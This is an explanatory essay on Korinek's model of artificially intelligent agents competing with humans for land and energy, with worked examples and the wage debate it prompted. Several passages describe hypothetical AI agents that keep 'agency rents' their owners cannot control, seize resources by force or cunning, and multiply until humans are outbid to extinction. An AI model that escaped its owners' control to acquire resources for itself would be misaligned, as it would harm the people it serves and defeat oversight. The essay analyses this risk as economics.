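# Korinek's "The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents" and the Malthusian risk to humans

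## What Korinek proposed and the economics behind it

In a series of talks in 2018 and 2019, the economist Anton Korinek, now at the University of Virginia, presented a model of an economy with two kinds of actor, humans and machines. He uses the term "artificially intelligent agent" (AIA) for a machine or program that behaves as a goal-directed economic actor rather than just a tool. He concluded that an economy can function with machines alone, producing only what machines use. He also concluded that when humans and machines both depend on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, growth in the number of machines can leave ordinary humans with too little to live on.

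The first conclusion is that machines would not always need human customers, because they can build things that other machines use up, such as power stations, chips and data centers. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) called the common reassurance that machines will always need humans to buy their output a fallacy. He repeated the point in a December 2025 lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, saying that an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" is perfectly possible, though he did not think people would want one.

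The second conclusion holds even if the machines are not hostile. In an interview with Newman (2018), in *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?*, Korinek said that even AI systems that respect human life would probably use a great deal of land and energy, and that the resulting rise in prices would impoverish humans. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business at his university, says that ordinary people could fall below subsistence in a modern version of a Malthusian catastrophe.

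### The versions of the work

Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins University, presented the first version in Philadelphia on 7 January 2018, in the American Economic Association session *Labor Markets in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In his abstract, humans initially own all the wealth, and the growth of artificially intelligent agents (AIAs) at first raises human consumption a good deal, even as it makes human labor redundant. But if AIAs can extract even small "agency rents" (income that an agent keeps because its owners cannot fully control it), competition over scarce factors drives the human population to zero in the long run. His slides include the equations and a proposition with three conditions under which humans avoid this outcome.

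By August 2018 the project had a new title and a broader scope. *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (Korinek, 2018) discussed "entities" in general, with humans and machines as two cases. The following month Korinek presented the work at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, as *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018). This version renamed the Malthusian frontier, meaning all the combinations of human and machine numbers that the economy can sustain, the "absorption frontier". It dropped the proposition about human survival and offered three policies: a regular subsistence income for humans, restricted property rights that only humans could hold, and efforts to steer technological progress. Korinek introduced the present title in a February 2019 talk at the University of Virginia, *The Rise of Artificially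 Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019), which added a discussion of agency and examples ranging from horses to governments.

The working paper dates from April 2019. Korinek listed it among his working papers in his CVs of September 2021 and July 2024, but the selection of research on his home page in December 2025 leaves it out. He seems never to have published it in a journal, and only the slides, the abstract and the university's summaries appear to be public. The January 2018 slides specify the simple case completely, so anyone can rework it, but they give no proof of the general result about human survival, which therefore deserves less weight.

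The idea has spread mostly through a joint paper on AI and income distribution, in which Korinek and Stiglitz raised the same "Malthusian destiny". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that humans could lose influence step by step, cites that paper.

### Malthus's mechanism, with and without machines

Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued in 1798 that population growth keeps most people poor. In a farming valley, for example, land is a *fixed factor*, an input to production whose supply cannot grow. If ten workers harvest 100 sacks of grain a year and an eleventh raises the harvest to 106, the *marginal product* of labor (the extra output from one more worker) is 6 sacks. This is lower than the first ten workers' average of 10 because the newcomer squeezes onto land that others already farm. In a competitive market each worker earns 6 sacks, since a farmer who loses any one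 of the eleven loses 6 sacks. Wages total 66 sacks, and the remaining 40 go to the landowner as *rent*, the income from owning the fixed factor.

*Subsistence* is the income at which workers can stay alive and raise just enough children to replace themselves. Suppose it is 5 sacks. At 6 sacks, families grow. Each new worker adds less than the last, so the wage falls, and population growth stops at about sixteen workers, when one more would add only 5 sacks. The harvest is then about 133 sacks and rent has risen to about 53, though every worker is poorer than before. A better plough would raise the marginal product for a generation or two, but families would grow again until the valley held more people on the same 5 sacks each. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the whole pre-industrial economy in these terms. One more human produced about as much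 as he or she ate, and was in that narrow sense dispensable.

Industrial growth broke the pattern because labor replaced land as the scarce input. New technologies made land less important to production, and people could build more machines whenever it was profitable. Technology began to improve steadily, by one and a half to two percent a year, and the population grew too slowly to keep pace. In advanced countries, both output and average returns to labor rose about twentyfold. On this account, high wages depend on the scarcity of human workers. That scarcity has lasted about two centuries, but no economic law guarantees it, and it would end if factories could produce any quantity of machines able to do any worker's job.

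In the valley, each such machine would do the work of one person and cost the equivalent of 3 sacks a year to power, repair and eventually replace. Adding machines is profitable as long as one more brings in over 3 sacks, so the marginal product of labor, human or mechanical, falls to 3 sacks. A human who lives on wages alone can then no longer buy the 5 sacks needed to survive. In Malthus's account, the population stops growing when wages fall to human subsistence. A machine population stops growing only at machine subsistence, which may be much lower, so machines could push wages below what humans need. The valley now harvests about 283 sacks, of which about 113 go to landowners as rent, so a human who owns land lives very well. The danger comes from the fixed supply of land and from who owns it. In the NBER slides, Korinek names the scarcity of irreproducible factors as the mechanism that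 endangers humanity.

Leontief had anticipated part of this in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which compared human workers with farm horses, whose role shrank and then disappeared once tractors arrived. Korinek used the comparison in 2019 beside a chart of the American horse population. He noted that horses and people had lived in symbiosis for centuries until the tractor made horses useless in agriculture. The comparison is a good warning about wages but a weaker forecast of what happens to humans overall, because humans, unlike horses, can own land and other assets.

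The economist Robin Hanson built a formal model. He announced a first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, in September 1998, and the fuller paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, followed in 2001. In the 2001 paper, computers first complement human workers and then, once they are cheap enough, replace them. Wages then fall along with the price of computers, and they can fall below human subsistence if machines subsist on less. This is the same result as in the valley, but in a growing economy. With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, annual growth of world output jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent. Humans who keep a constant share of capital can become rich while their wages collapse.

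Hanson, however, assumed that the human population grows at a fixed rate, so losing wages could not shrink it. In Korinek's model, the human population, like the machine population, depends on what its members can obtain, so humans can die out.

### Humans and machines on the same footing

That step required describing humans and machines in the same terms, which standard economics does not do. Textbooks treat humans as agents and machines as objects, with a separate vocabulary for each. In January 2018, Korinek compared the two vocabularies and observed that they correspond term by term.

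| | Humans as agents | Machines as objects | Either one, in Korinek's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | Consumption | Investment | Absorbs resources |
| What it contributes | Labor | Capital services | Supplies a factor of production |
| What describes its behavior | Preferences | Technology | Behaves in a describable way |
| How its numbers change | Population growth | Accumulation and wear | Follows a law of motion |

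Korinek's central term is *absorption*, which means whatever an entity uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself, such as a family's groceries or a data center's electricity. The law of motion gives the number of entities in the next period, based on how many exist now and how much each one absorbs. The population holds steady at *subsistence absorption* and shrinks below that level. An entity can be described as maximizing either its utility or its own growth, and Korinek treats the two descriptions as interchangeable.

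The framework is conventional. If the human population is fixed and machines accumulate and wear out, it reduces to the standard growth model. If the human population instead depends on subsistence, it reduces to Malthus's model. A critic of Korinek's conclusions therefore has to object to something more specific than the framework's basic accounting.

None of the four features involves an inner life. A machine that draws a kilowatt-hour leaves one less for heating a house, whether or not the machine experiences anything. Korinek says explicitly that absorbing resources requires neither consciousness nor a soul, and he mentions computer viruses as an example of resources changing hands outside any market. Similarly, "utility" here summarizes a pattern in what an entity does and doesn't imply that the entity enjoys it. In the 2019 talk, he also offered a definition from evolutionary psychology,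 in which agents are constructs of the human mind. People attribute a goal to a bee, a bee colony or a firm because doing so helps them predict what it will do next.

Korinek liked to introduce these ideas with a visitor from another galaxy who watches humans and machines interact and tries to work out which controls which. He told his university, for Darden School of Business' *AI and the Future of Work*, that people tend to machines when they beep and plug them in when they need power, so the visitor would probably conclude that two moderately intelligent kinds of entity were living in symbiosis. The story proves little. People who expect to sell phones, not the phones themselves, decide how many the factories build next year. The symmetric description is valid whoever makes that decision, so it cannot establish that machines absorb anything on their own account.

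Korinek sorted American spending in the second quarter of 2018, when gross domestic product ran at an annual rate of $20.4 trillion. He assigned 68 percent to human absorption, 18 percent to machines and 17 percent to government as a shared category (the total passes 100 because the country imported more than it exported). The machine share is simply private investment. Korinek thought it was far too low, since companies record most spending on artificially intelligent agents as a running expense, but it also includes new houses, which people live in.

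More recently, in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026), Korinek distinguishes four stages of AI: tool, advisor, delegated agent, and autonomous actor. He sees the economy as moving rapidly from the second stage to the third. A delegated agent still works toward objectives that humans set, whereas the AIA that competes with humans for its own upkeep belongs to the fourth stage.

### Corporations and enhanced humans as AIAs

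The framework describes an entity only by its absorption, supply, behavior and growth, so it also fits entities that are not machines. Korinek's first alternative reading was the high-tech corporation, which absorbs large amounts of resources to maintain and improve itself and accumulates wealth, while its shareholders have very limited rights of control. He told the Darden School of Business that Google and Facebook were the most tangible AIAs of the day, and the school's article cites the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. In the 2019 talk, he extended the category to governments, religious institutions and non-profits, and suggested that the algorithms inside an AI-powered company become stakeholders too. His example was Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's algorithms, whose goals need not match.

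On this reading, the race with AIAs may already have begun. Korinek cited the rising price of programmers and of land in Silicon Valley, labor's falling share of income and the growing savings of technology companies. He also estimated that the "AIA-economy" had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human economy almost stagnated. Much of that contrast comes from the choice of price index. If incomes rise 4 percent in a year while the prices of things that machines absorb, such as computing equipment, fall 8 percent, real growth measured in those things is about 13 percent. If the price of a human basket of housing, food and medical care rises 2 percent over the same year, real growth measured against that basket is about 2 percent. The gap reflects a real difference in whose needs are getting cheaper to meet, but it is not evidence that anything other than humans directs the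 spending. In the NBER slides, Korinek said only that these developments are "consistent with" the rise of AIAs. They are also consistent with restrictive building rules in California and with globalization.

The other reading concerns people. Korinek thinks wealth already augments some of them, because someone with tight control over a powerful corporation can be analyzed together with it as a single goal-directed entity. Biological enhancement could go further if the richest can buy superior physical and mental abilities, a possibility for which he borrowed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's division of a future humanity into "gods" and "the useless". Enhanced humans would absorb a growing share of resources, and the economics for everyone else would be the same as with machines. But a law that reserved land for humans would not protect the unenhanced, because their competitors would be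 human too.

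## The model step by step

In the January 2018 slides, Korinek reduces the economy to two populations, a single good, and a single input in fixed supply. The worked example uses illustrative numbers that are not his.

### Populations, output and balance

The law of motion gives the size of each population in the next period:

L^i′ = G^i(x^i) L^i

The superscript i is a label that stands for h (humans) or m (machines). L^i is the population now and L^i′ is the population one period later. Each member absorbs x^i, and the growth function G^i gives the population's growth factor at that level of absorption. If G^i is 1.02, the population grows by 2 percent over the period. At subsistence absorption, written s^i, G^i is exactly 1. Korinek measures both populations in efficiency units, so one very capable machine can count as several.

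In his 2019 talk, Korinek gave one version of the human growth function. People multiply at a normal rate as long as they have enough to subsist, and any shortfall reduces the next generation in proportion. If the normal rate is 1 percent, a population that gets a tenth less than it needs shrinks by about 9 percent.

Output comes from the fixed factor and from labor:

Y = T^α (A^h L^h + A^m L^m)^(1−α)

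Y is output and T is the fixed factor, which Korinek sets to 1. A^h and A^m are the productivities of a human and a machine. Human and machine contributions add up, so the two are perfect substitutes. If A^h is 1 and A^m is 4, for example, one machine can always do the work of four people. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on T. In a competitive market, α is also the share of output that goes to the owners of T as rent.

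The remaining share, 1−α, goes to labor. Each human earns the marginal product of human labor, MPL^h, which equals (1−α) A^h (A^h L^h + A^m L^m)^(−α). The formula for a machine is the same, except that A^m replaces the first A^h. An extra worker of either kind therefore lowers the pay of both kinds.

In a steady state neither population grows or shrinks, so each member absorbs exactly its subsistence amount and together they use up everything the economy produces:

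s^h L^h + s^m L^m = Y

Every steady state thus leaves the average human at subsistence, however productive the machines are, as in the valley with the better plough. In the long run of this model, machines are good for humans only if they increase the number of humans. That is a strange measure of welfare, and it follows from Malthus's assumption about population, not from anything about machines.

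### When machines help humans

Korinek's first proposition is about the largest number of humans that the economy can sustain, which he calls the Malthusian maximum for humans. If machines are not productive enough, the economy has no machines at this maximum.

The condition follows from a thought experiment. Take an economy with humans only and write L̄^h for the number it supports. Its steady state is s^h L̄^h = (A^h L̄^h)^(1−α). Now add one machine. Its marginal product is (1−α) A^m (A^h L̄^h)^(−α), and the steady-state equation implies that the last term equals s^h/A^h. The machine therefore adds (1−α) A^m s^h/A^h to output and costs s^m to maintain. It leaves something over for humans only if

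(1−α) A^m/s^m > A^h/s^h.

The ratio A/s is output capacity per unit of upkeep. Because of the factor 1−α, a machine must do more than beat a human on this ratio before humans gain from it. Humans in the machine-free economy live on both wages and rent, whereas a machine has to cover its upkeep from its marginal product alone. If α is one half, the machine's ratio must be twice a human's before humans gain. A machine with one and a half times the human ratio would outperform every worker and still reduce the number of people the land could feed.

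The size of the human population depends only on the ratio, so halving a machine's upkeep has the same effect as doubling its productivity. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, expected AI to become more productive. They also expected it to become cheaper to reproduce, since computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years. The biology that turns food and housing into more humans barely changes. Taken literally, a doubling every two years means machines would go from parity with humans to the threshold of two in two years, and to a hundredfold advantage in a little over thirteen.

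### The frontier in numbers

Let α be 1/2, let A^h, s^h and s^m all be 1, and let A^m be 4. In the steady state without machines, L^h equals its square root, so the human population is 1 unit (say, a billion people). They produce 1 unit of output and receive half of it as wages and half as rent.

Machines are above the threshold, so humans can do better. Humans do best when one more machine would produce just enough to cover its own upkeep of one unit. A machine's marginal product is 2/Y in this example, so output must be 2. Humans and machines together absorb those 2 units. Output is the square root of their combined labor, L^h + 4L^m, so that labor must be 4. The solution is 1.33 humans and 0.67 machines.

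The human wage has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, a quarter of what a person needs. The other 0.75 comes from rent. More people live in this economy than in the one without machines, but almost none of them could survive on their wages alone.

| Who owns T | Humans | Machines | Output | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with no machines in existence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Humans own all of it (human maximum) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
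| Humans own five ninths | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Humans own half | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.11 | 0.16 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.13 |

The rows from the human maximum downward lie on what Korinek calls the dynamic Malthusian frontier. This is the set of efficient steady states, where neither population could be larger without the other being smaller. (He also defines a static frontier, the efficient pairs that the economy could reach next period from today's populations.) The machine-free economy is no longer on the frontier once A^m is 4, because the human maximum has more humans and more machines. Along the frontier from the human maximum, the machine population grows only as the human population shrinks. Output rises throughout and is highest when no humans are left, so total output is a poor guide to how humans are faring.

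In a competitive economy, ownership of T determines where on the frontier the economy ends up. At the human maximum, each machine absorbs its marginal product, which equals its upkeep, while humans receive their wages and all the rent. Korinek says this could mean either that humans own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". The two are equivalent because a machine that earns exactly its upkeep yields nothing to an owner. In his conference abstract for the American Economic Association, he says more generally that humans owning the AIAs amounts to humans having more wealth.

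So in this model, emancipating machines harms humans only if the machines own land. When machines own half the land (T), their rent supports 2.18 units of them, far more than machine wages could. The extra machines push the human wage down to 0.16, and humans also lose half the rent. The human population falls to 0.93, slightly below its level before machines existed.

Korinek's later version for the National Bureau of Economic Research described a position on the frontier as "command over resources", which an AIA could also gain outside the market, by force or superior cunning. The arithmetic stays the same if "owns half of T" means only that machines receive half the rent.

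The frontier compares steady states, but the transition to one can look much better than the steady state itself. Suppose each population grows in direct proportion to what it absorbs, humans own all of T, and 0.1 machines appear beside the 1 unit of humans. A machine then earns about 1.69, well above its upkeep, so machines multiply quickly. Human income per head rises to about 5 percent above subsistence by the fourth period, then population growth brings it back down as the economy approaches 1.33 humans. If births respond more slowly, or if machines keep improving, income stays above subsistence for longer.

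Korinek and Stiglitz told a similar story in words. At first, AI puts little pressure on scarce resources. Much of what it needs, such as silicon, is of little interest to people, and humanity gains a great deal from trade. Competition for land and energy becomes fierce only later. A society in the early phase would have trouble telling from its prosperity which point on the frontier it was heading for.

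### An economy without humans

When machines hold all of T, the steady state has 4 machines and output of 4. Humans could still find work, but the wage would be about 0.13 and they need 1 to subsist, so their population shrinks to zero.

The machines receive 2 units as pay and 2 as rent and spend all 4 on their own upkeep and replacement, so the economy does not run short of customers. In his 2024 paper on economic policy, Korinek expected that well before humans disappear, demand would begin shifting from human consumption to AI-driven investment in energy, computing and hardware.

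In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an economy where the opposite happens. Machines make all the fish and coconuts, workers earn nothing, and the owners want only ten of each. Demand stops at 200 units although the machines could produce 10,000, so full automation shrinks the economy. Imas notes that Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford have made similar arguments.

Imas and Korinek reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about whether the recipients of income ever have enough. Imas's owners are people with fixed wants, so they have no reason to build machines that nobody will pay to use. In Korinek's model, any income above subsistence goes into creating more machines or humans, which use resources in turn, so productive capacity never sits idle for lack of buyers. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions. Korinek's requires machines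 that control income and spend it on themselves, so it does not apply to robots owned by humans whose wants are satisfied.

The existence of a machine-only steady state does not mean that today's economy could reach it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats reaching it as a separate problem of accumulation. People now save part of their labor income, and those savings help to pay for automation. The problem is to find the threshold at which automated production generates enough resources to finance its own further growth without those savings. Korinek's slides do not include such a threshold.

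### The Iron Law of Population

Korinek's second proposition returns to the general case, with many goods and no particular production function. He named it the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population", a pun on Malthus. If machine productivity A^m keeps growing in the long run, both the marginal product of human labor and the number of humans go to zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

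1. Humans remain at the human maximum, which Korinek glosses as no "property rights" for AIAs.
2. AIAs have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human consumption goods.
3. Human labor is essential to at least one good that AIAs cannot do without.

The condition about fixed factors is hard to meet because a single input that both humans and machines need is enough to break it. Data centers do not need topsoil, but like farms and houses, they need land and power. The condition would hold for silicon but not for energy.

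Essential labor affects the human population through wages. Suppose some step in making machines always required people, and human labor therefore earned 1 percent of output however many machines there were. Humans who owned nothing could then sustain a population of 1 once output reached 100, and their number would keep rising with output. This can't happen in the simple case, where machines are perfect substitutes for people and can do anything a person can.

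*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which AI systems evolve by natural selection. Some provide services to humans and replicate less as a result, while others use all their resources to replicate. Humans can restore AI systems after a shared failure, such as a fault in the infrastructure that many copies run on. If AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions they cannot drive humans to extinction. Once they can grow without human help, human population decline can become self-reinforcing and end in extinction.

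In this account, humans decline because self-directed AI activity harms them, not because they are outbid for land, as there is no land market. In both models, it matters whether AI still needs people. Because the models are so different, this agreement makes Korinek's condition about essential labor more credible, though it does not show that the condition will hold.

### How much depends on the fixed factor

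The claim that human wages go to zero depends on T. In the simple case, the wage at the human maximum is A^h s^m/A^m, which is 0.25 in the example and falls to 0.01 if A^m rises to 100. Staying at the human maximum therefore protects the size of the human population but not wages.

If α is zero, production needs no land. Output becomes A^h L^h + A^m L^m, and a human earns A^h no matter how many machines there are. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, obtains a richer version of this result. He assumes constant returns to labor and computing power, with no fixed factor, and lets computing power grow without limit. In the long run, a worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Average wages end up higher than before artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all economically useful work), even though labor's share of total income goes to zero.

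Korinek does not dispute the logic. In his August 2018 synopsis, he reported from joint work with Stiglitz that workers are "not necessarily hurt" when machines can multiply without limit. But if land or another irreproducible factor matters, its owners eventually receive the whole surplus and workers lose. Restrepo and Korinek thus differ mainly about whether the economy is limited by something that machines cannot make.

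### A test of the claim about human numbers

The slides state the second proposition without proof, but Korinek's equations are enough to check what it claims about the size of the human population. The test below does not come from Korinek.

Suppose humans hold a share θ of T that they cannot lose or sell. The production function has constant returns to scale, so half the land with half the labor yields half the output. Humans could therefore fence off their share, work it without machines and sustain a population of θL̄^h, which is θ times their machine-free number. In the example, half of T would sustain a population of 0.5. Trading with the machines cannot leave humans worse off, since they would trade only if the market paid at least as much for their land and labor as they could produce alone. If their number fell below θL̄^h, each of them could absorb more than subsistence, and the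 population would recover. This floor does not depend on A^m, so no improvement in machines can lower it.

In practice humans would be far above the floor, because better machines raise the rent on human land. Suppose A^m is 100 and humans own half of T. The steady state then has about 18.9 units of humans and 56.2 of machines, and output is about 75. A human earns less than 0.01 by working and lives almost entirely on rent. This economy meets none of Korinek's three conditions, because humans are below their maximum of 25.3, machines compete for T, and human labor is dispensable. The human population is still nearly nineteen times as large as it was without machines.

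As machines become more productive, the share of T that humans need to support a given population also shrinks. To keep 1 unit of humans alive, humans must own five ninths of T when A^m is 4, but only about 2 percent when A^m is 100. The human population goes to zero only if the human share does, and in this example the share would have to fall faster than machine productivity rises.

The proposition as worded in the slides is therefore too strong for the simple case. It also has to assume that humans who leave the human maximum keep losing property until they own almost nothing. The agency rents to which Korinek's abstract attributes the decline of humans could have this effect, but only if AIAs kept spending them on more of T. A fixed share of the rent, however unfair, would leave humans with a smaller but lasting population.

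Korinek and Stiglitz had proposed something close to a secure share a month before the slides. Their paper describes a human "reservation", in which the law would bar humans from transferring the scarce factors they start out with, so that they could keep using them whatever the market price. The ban would be necessary because people would be tempted to sell. They may be less patient than AI systems, which may also earn more from the same land and so offer more for it. Energy is used up, so humans would need permanent usage rights to it or an income that rises with its price.

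Even a secure share for humanity as a whole would not protect every person. L^h is calculated as if humans divided the rent equally. Someone who owns no land and receives none of the rent has only the wage, which is a quarter of subsistence even at the human maximum in the first example.

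## Would wages and abundance protect humans?

People who own no land would have to live on their wages, so their living standards would depend on what happens to wages. Economists agree on more of this than the public debate suggests. In nearly all their models, labor's share of total income collapses once machines can do every job. They disagree about what happens to wages themselves, which could rise even while shrinking as a share of a much larger economy.

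### The case that workers lose

Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, start with the short run. Machine labor M substitutes perfectly for human labor H, and both work with capital K, so output is Y = F(K, H + M). One more machine adds its marginal product to output and earns that amount. It also makes labor slightly less scarce relative to capital, which lowers the wage. If 100 workers earn 10 each and the extra machine lowers the wage to 9.95, the workers lose 5 in total and the owners of capital gain 5. The loss and the gain always match if production has constant returns to scale.

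In the long run, capital can grow in step with the machines and return the wage to its original level, unless land or another resource that nobody can make limits production. Workers can lose even if production uses no land, because they still need land for housing. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city where rich property owners take the center, while workers move to cheaper housing at the edge and commute longer.

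The fixed supply of land puts workers at risk, but it also makes land easy to tax, because taxing rent does not reduce the amount of land. Taxing wages, by contrast, can discourage work. In principle, a government could give the proceeds of a tax on rent to workers and leave everyone better off than before the machines. Without such help, workers might face unemployment instead of very low pay. People who cannot afford to eat properly work badly, so employers may not hire anyone at a starvation wage.

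In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organization Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guessed that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His long-run argument is that innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, it can no longer make up for the scarcity of land and energy, and each additional machine lowers wages.

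That is a good reason to think wages cannot rise forever, but it has little bearing on the next 20 years. Barnett's nearer-term forecast depends on a different bottleneck. Computing hardware may multiply much faster than railways, factories and the other equipment workers use. He concedes that AI could also speed up construction and research, and he finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years before falling. He also separates wages from welfare, since people could live on dividends, government support or charity.

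### The case that wages rise

The optimists' main argument is that machines may be very good substitutes for people without being perfect ones. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For perfect substitutes it is infinite. In an essay called *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell gives an example where the elasticity is 2:

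Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

A and B are the productivities of capital (K) and labor (L). With B and L fixed at 1, raising effective capital AK from 1 to 100 raises output from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11. Labor has become dispensable, since capital alone could produce 100. Labor's share of income has fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent, but workers earn more than five times as much as before.

Restrepo reaches his optimistic result about average wages without assuming that machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. If a small group of workers walled itself off and worked exactly as people did before AGI, it would produce output worth at least its old wages. A competitive economy puts workers where they add most to output, so they must earn at least as much outside the wall. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs another finite resource, because the group would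 have to compete with the machines for it. He expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, though this reassures mainly people who own land.

Trammell also questions the common worry that nobody will pay a person to do what a robot can do for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's skilled work, the owner of the power plant can charge as much for it as a day's skilled work is worth. Cheap robots in one industry do lower wages there, but to lower wages across the whole economy in this way, robots must crowd one another, for instance by leaving each worker with less land or energy. Trammell thinks people often leave out this premise.

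Customers might also want some services specifically from humans. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's guess that these will include childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They add that total spending on horses and sailboats has never approached zero, even though motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of their work. This makes Korinek's older comparison between workers and farm horses seem a little less bleak. It supports the idea that some demand for human work will last, though that demand may be too small to support billions of people.

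### Why comparative advantage is not enough

Humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, as a popular reply to Barnett points out, but this doesn't settle the matter. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by performing it, even if they are worse at everything.

Suppose a person can make 2 loaves of bread or give 2 haircuts a day after paying the market price for land and power. A machine can make 100 loaves or give 50 haircuts. Each haircut means 2 fewer loaves from the machine, but only 1 fewer from the person. The person should therefore cut hair and buy bread. If a haircut sells for 2 loaves, the person earns 4 loaves a day, twice as many as they could make themselves, but will still starve if they need 5 to live.

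Trade guarantees only that people do at least as well as they could by themselves, which depends on what they have besides their labor. A person with a field might have grown enough for 6 loaves before the machines arrived. If machines have since bid up the rent on fields, someone who doesn't own one can no longer fall back on growing that much. Barnett says the question is whether people can find jobs that pay a meaningfully high wage, because anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage.

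Restrepo adds that when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative price. Human workers would be like the small country, so growth in the machine economy would not keep raising their pay.

### How much the fixed factor matters

Trammell and Korinek's review makes it possible to say exactly where the two sides part. Their production function with a fixed factor is

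Y = A F(K, L)^ᾱ W^(1−ᾱ).

W is the fixed factor, which Korinek's slides call T. The exponent ᾱ is one minus the share of output that goes to the owners of W, so ᾱ = 1−α if α is the land share, as in the slides. F combines capital and labor, with a substitution parameter ρ that equals 1 for perfect substitutes and 0 when the elasticity of substitution is 1. Trammell and Korinek show that when technical progress makes only capital more productive, wages rise only if ᾱ is greater than ρ.

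The condition is easier to interpret in terms of the elasticity of substitution, ε. Since ρ = 1 − 1/ε, the wage moves in proportion to

F^(1/ε − α).

As machines multiply, F grows. The term 1/ε measures how much workers gain from having more capital to complement them, and α measures how much they lose from crowding onto the same land. Wages rise as long as ε is below 1/α. Trammell and Korinek put α, the share of natural resources, below 5 percent and say it is not appreciably rising. At 5 percent, wages fall only if the elasticity ε is above 20. Today it is no higher than about 1, so machines would have to become almost perfect substitutes before the scarcity of land outweighed the benefit of machines to workers.

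α also affects how quickly wages would fall if machines did become perfect substitutes. In Korinek's model, the wage is then proportional to the combined labor of humans and machines raised to the power −α. The worked example set α at one half, so a hundredfold increase in combined labor cuts the wage to a tenth. With α at 5 percent, the same increase cuts the wage by about a fifth, and cutting it to a tenth would take a 10^20-fold increase. The final steady state is much further away but just as bad for wages, because machines still multiply until an additional machine produces only enough to cover its own upkeep.

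These calculations assume a constant land share, which becomes less plausible as the economy grows. If machines cannot easily substitute for land or energy, the share of income going to the owners of those resources rises toward 100 percent as machines accumulate, and growth stalls. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, since human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the earth's surface. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a land shortage would direct innovation toward using land more efficiently. The 5 percent figure is therefore strong evidence that land scarcity won't make wages collapse soon, but it is weak evidence about an economy thousands of times larger. Sunlight is also a poor guide to how much electricity a country can deliver next year, which depends on power plants and transmission lines.

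Even a small land share in production removes much of the prospect of rising wages. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if one factor of production is fixed, such as land, progress that helps capital and labor equally leaves wages flat in the long run.

Wages could also fall without a shortage of land. Suppose robots can produce goods alone, while people need equipment. As robots improve, investors put their money into robots, leaving people with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, wages rise only when human productivity grows more than half as fast as robot efficiency. Trammell considers this a serious possibility, which makes him more pessimistic about wages than the land share alone would.

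Nobody can yet say where wages would settle. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) found that wages might rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines become able to do everything. However, Trammell and Korinek's review points out that different versions of such a model can fit the same present-day data and still imply quite different wages after full automation, so the predicted collapse depends partly on a modeling choice that the data cannot settle. Replying to Trammell's essay, Barnett called its conditions for falling wages almost exactly the same as his own. The two disagree mostly about how likely those conditions are.

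### Children and copies

Korinek's result about human numbers also depends on the assumption that people have more children whenever they have more than enough to live on, which is not true in rich countries. In his 2019 talk, Korinek said this Malthusian model of population growth is relevant in less developed countries, and he listed two alternatives. In one, population grows at a fixed rate. In the other, people spend extra resources on education and health, which increases what each person can do instead of the number of people.

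This greatly changes the outlook for living standards. In the worked example, α is one half and humans own all of T. If the human population stays at 1 unit, each human receives 1.25 times subsistence when a machine is 4 times as productive as a person, and about 25 times subsistence when it is 100 times as productive. In Korinek's version, the economy with machines 100 times as productive would instead support about 25 units of humans at bare subsistence. Wages are tiny in both versions, so the gain goes to people who receive rent.

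Having fewer children does not protect wages, because only the machine population has to grow as Malthus described. Companies can expand that population quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that with software as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and at that pace it would grow a thousandfold in a little over eight years. Companies can copy software even faster, but each copy needs a chip and power.

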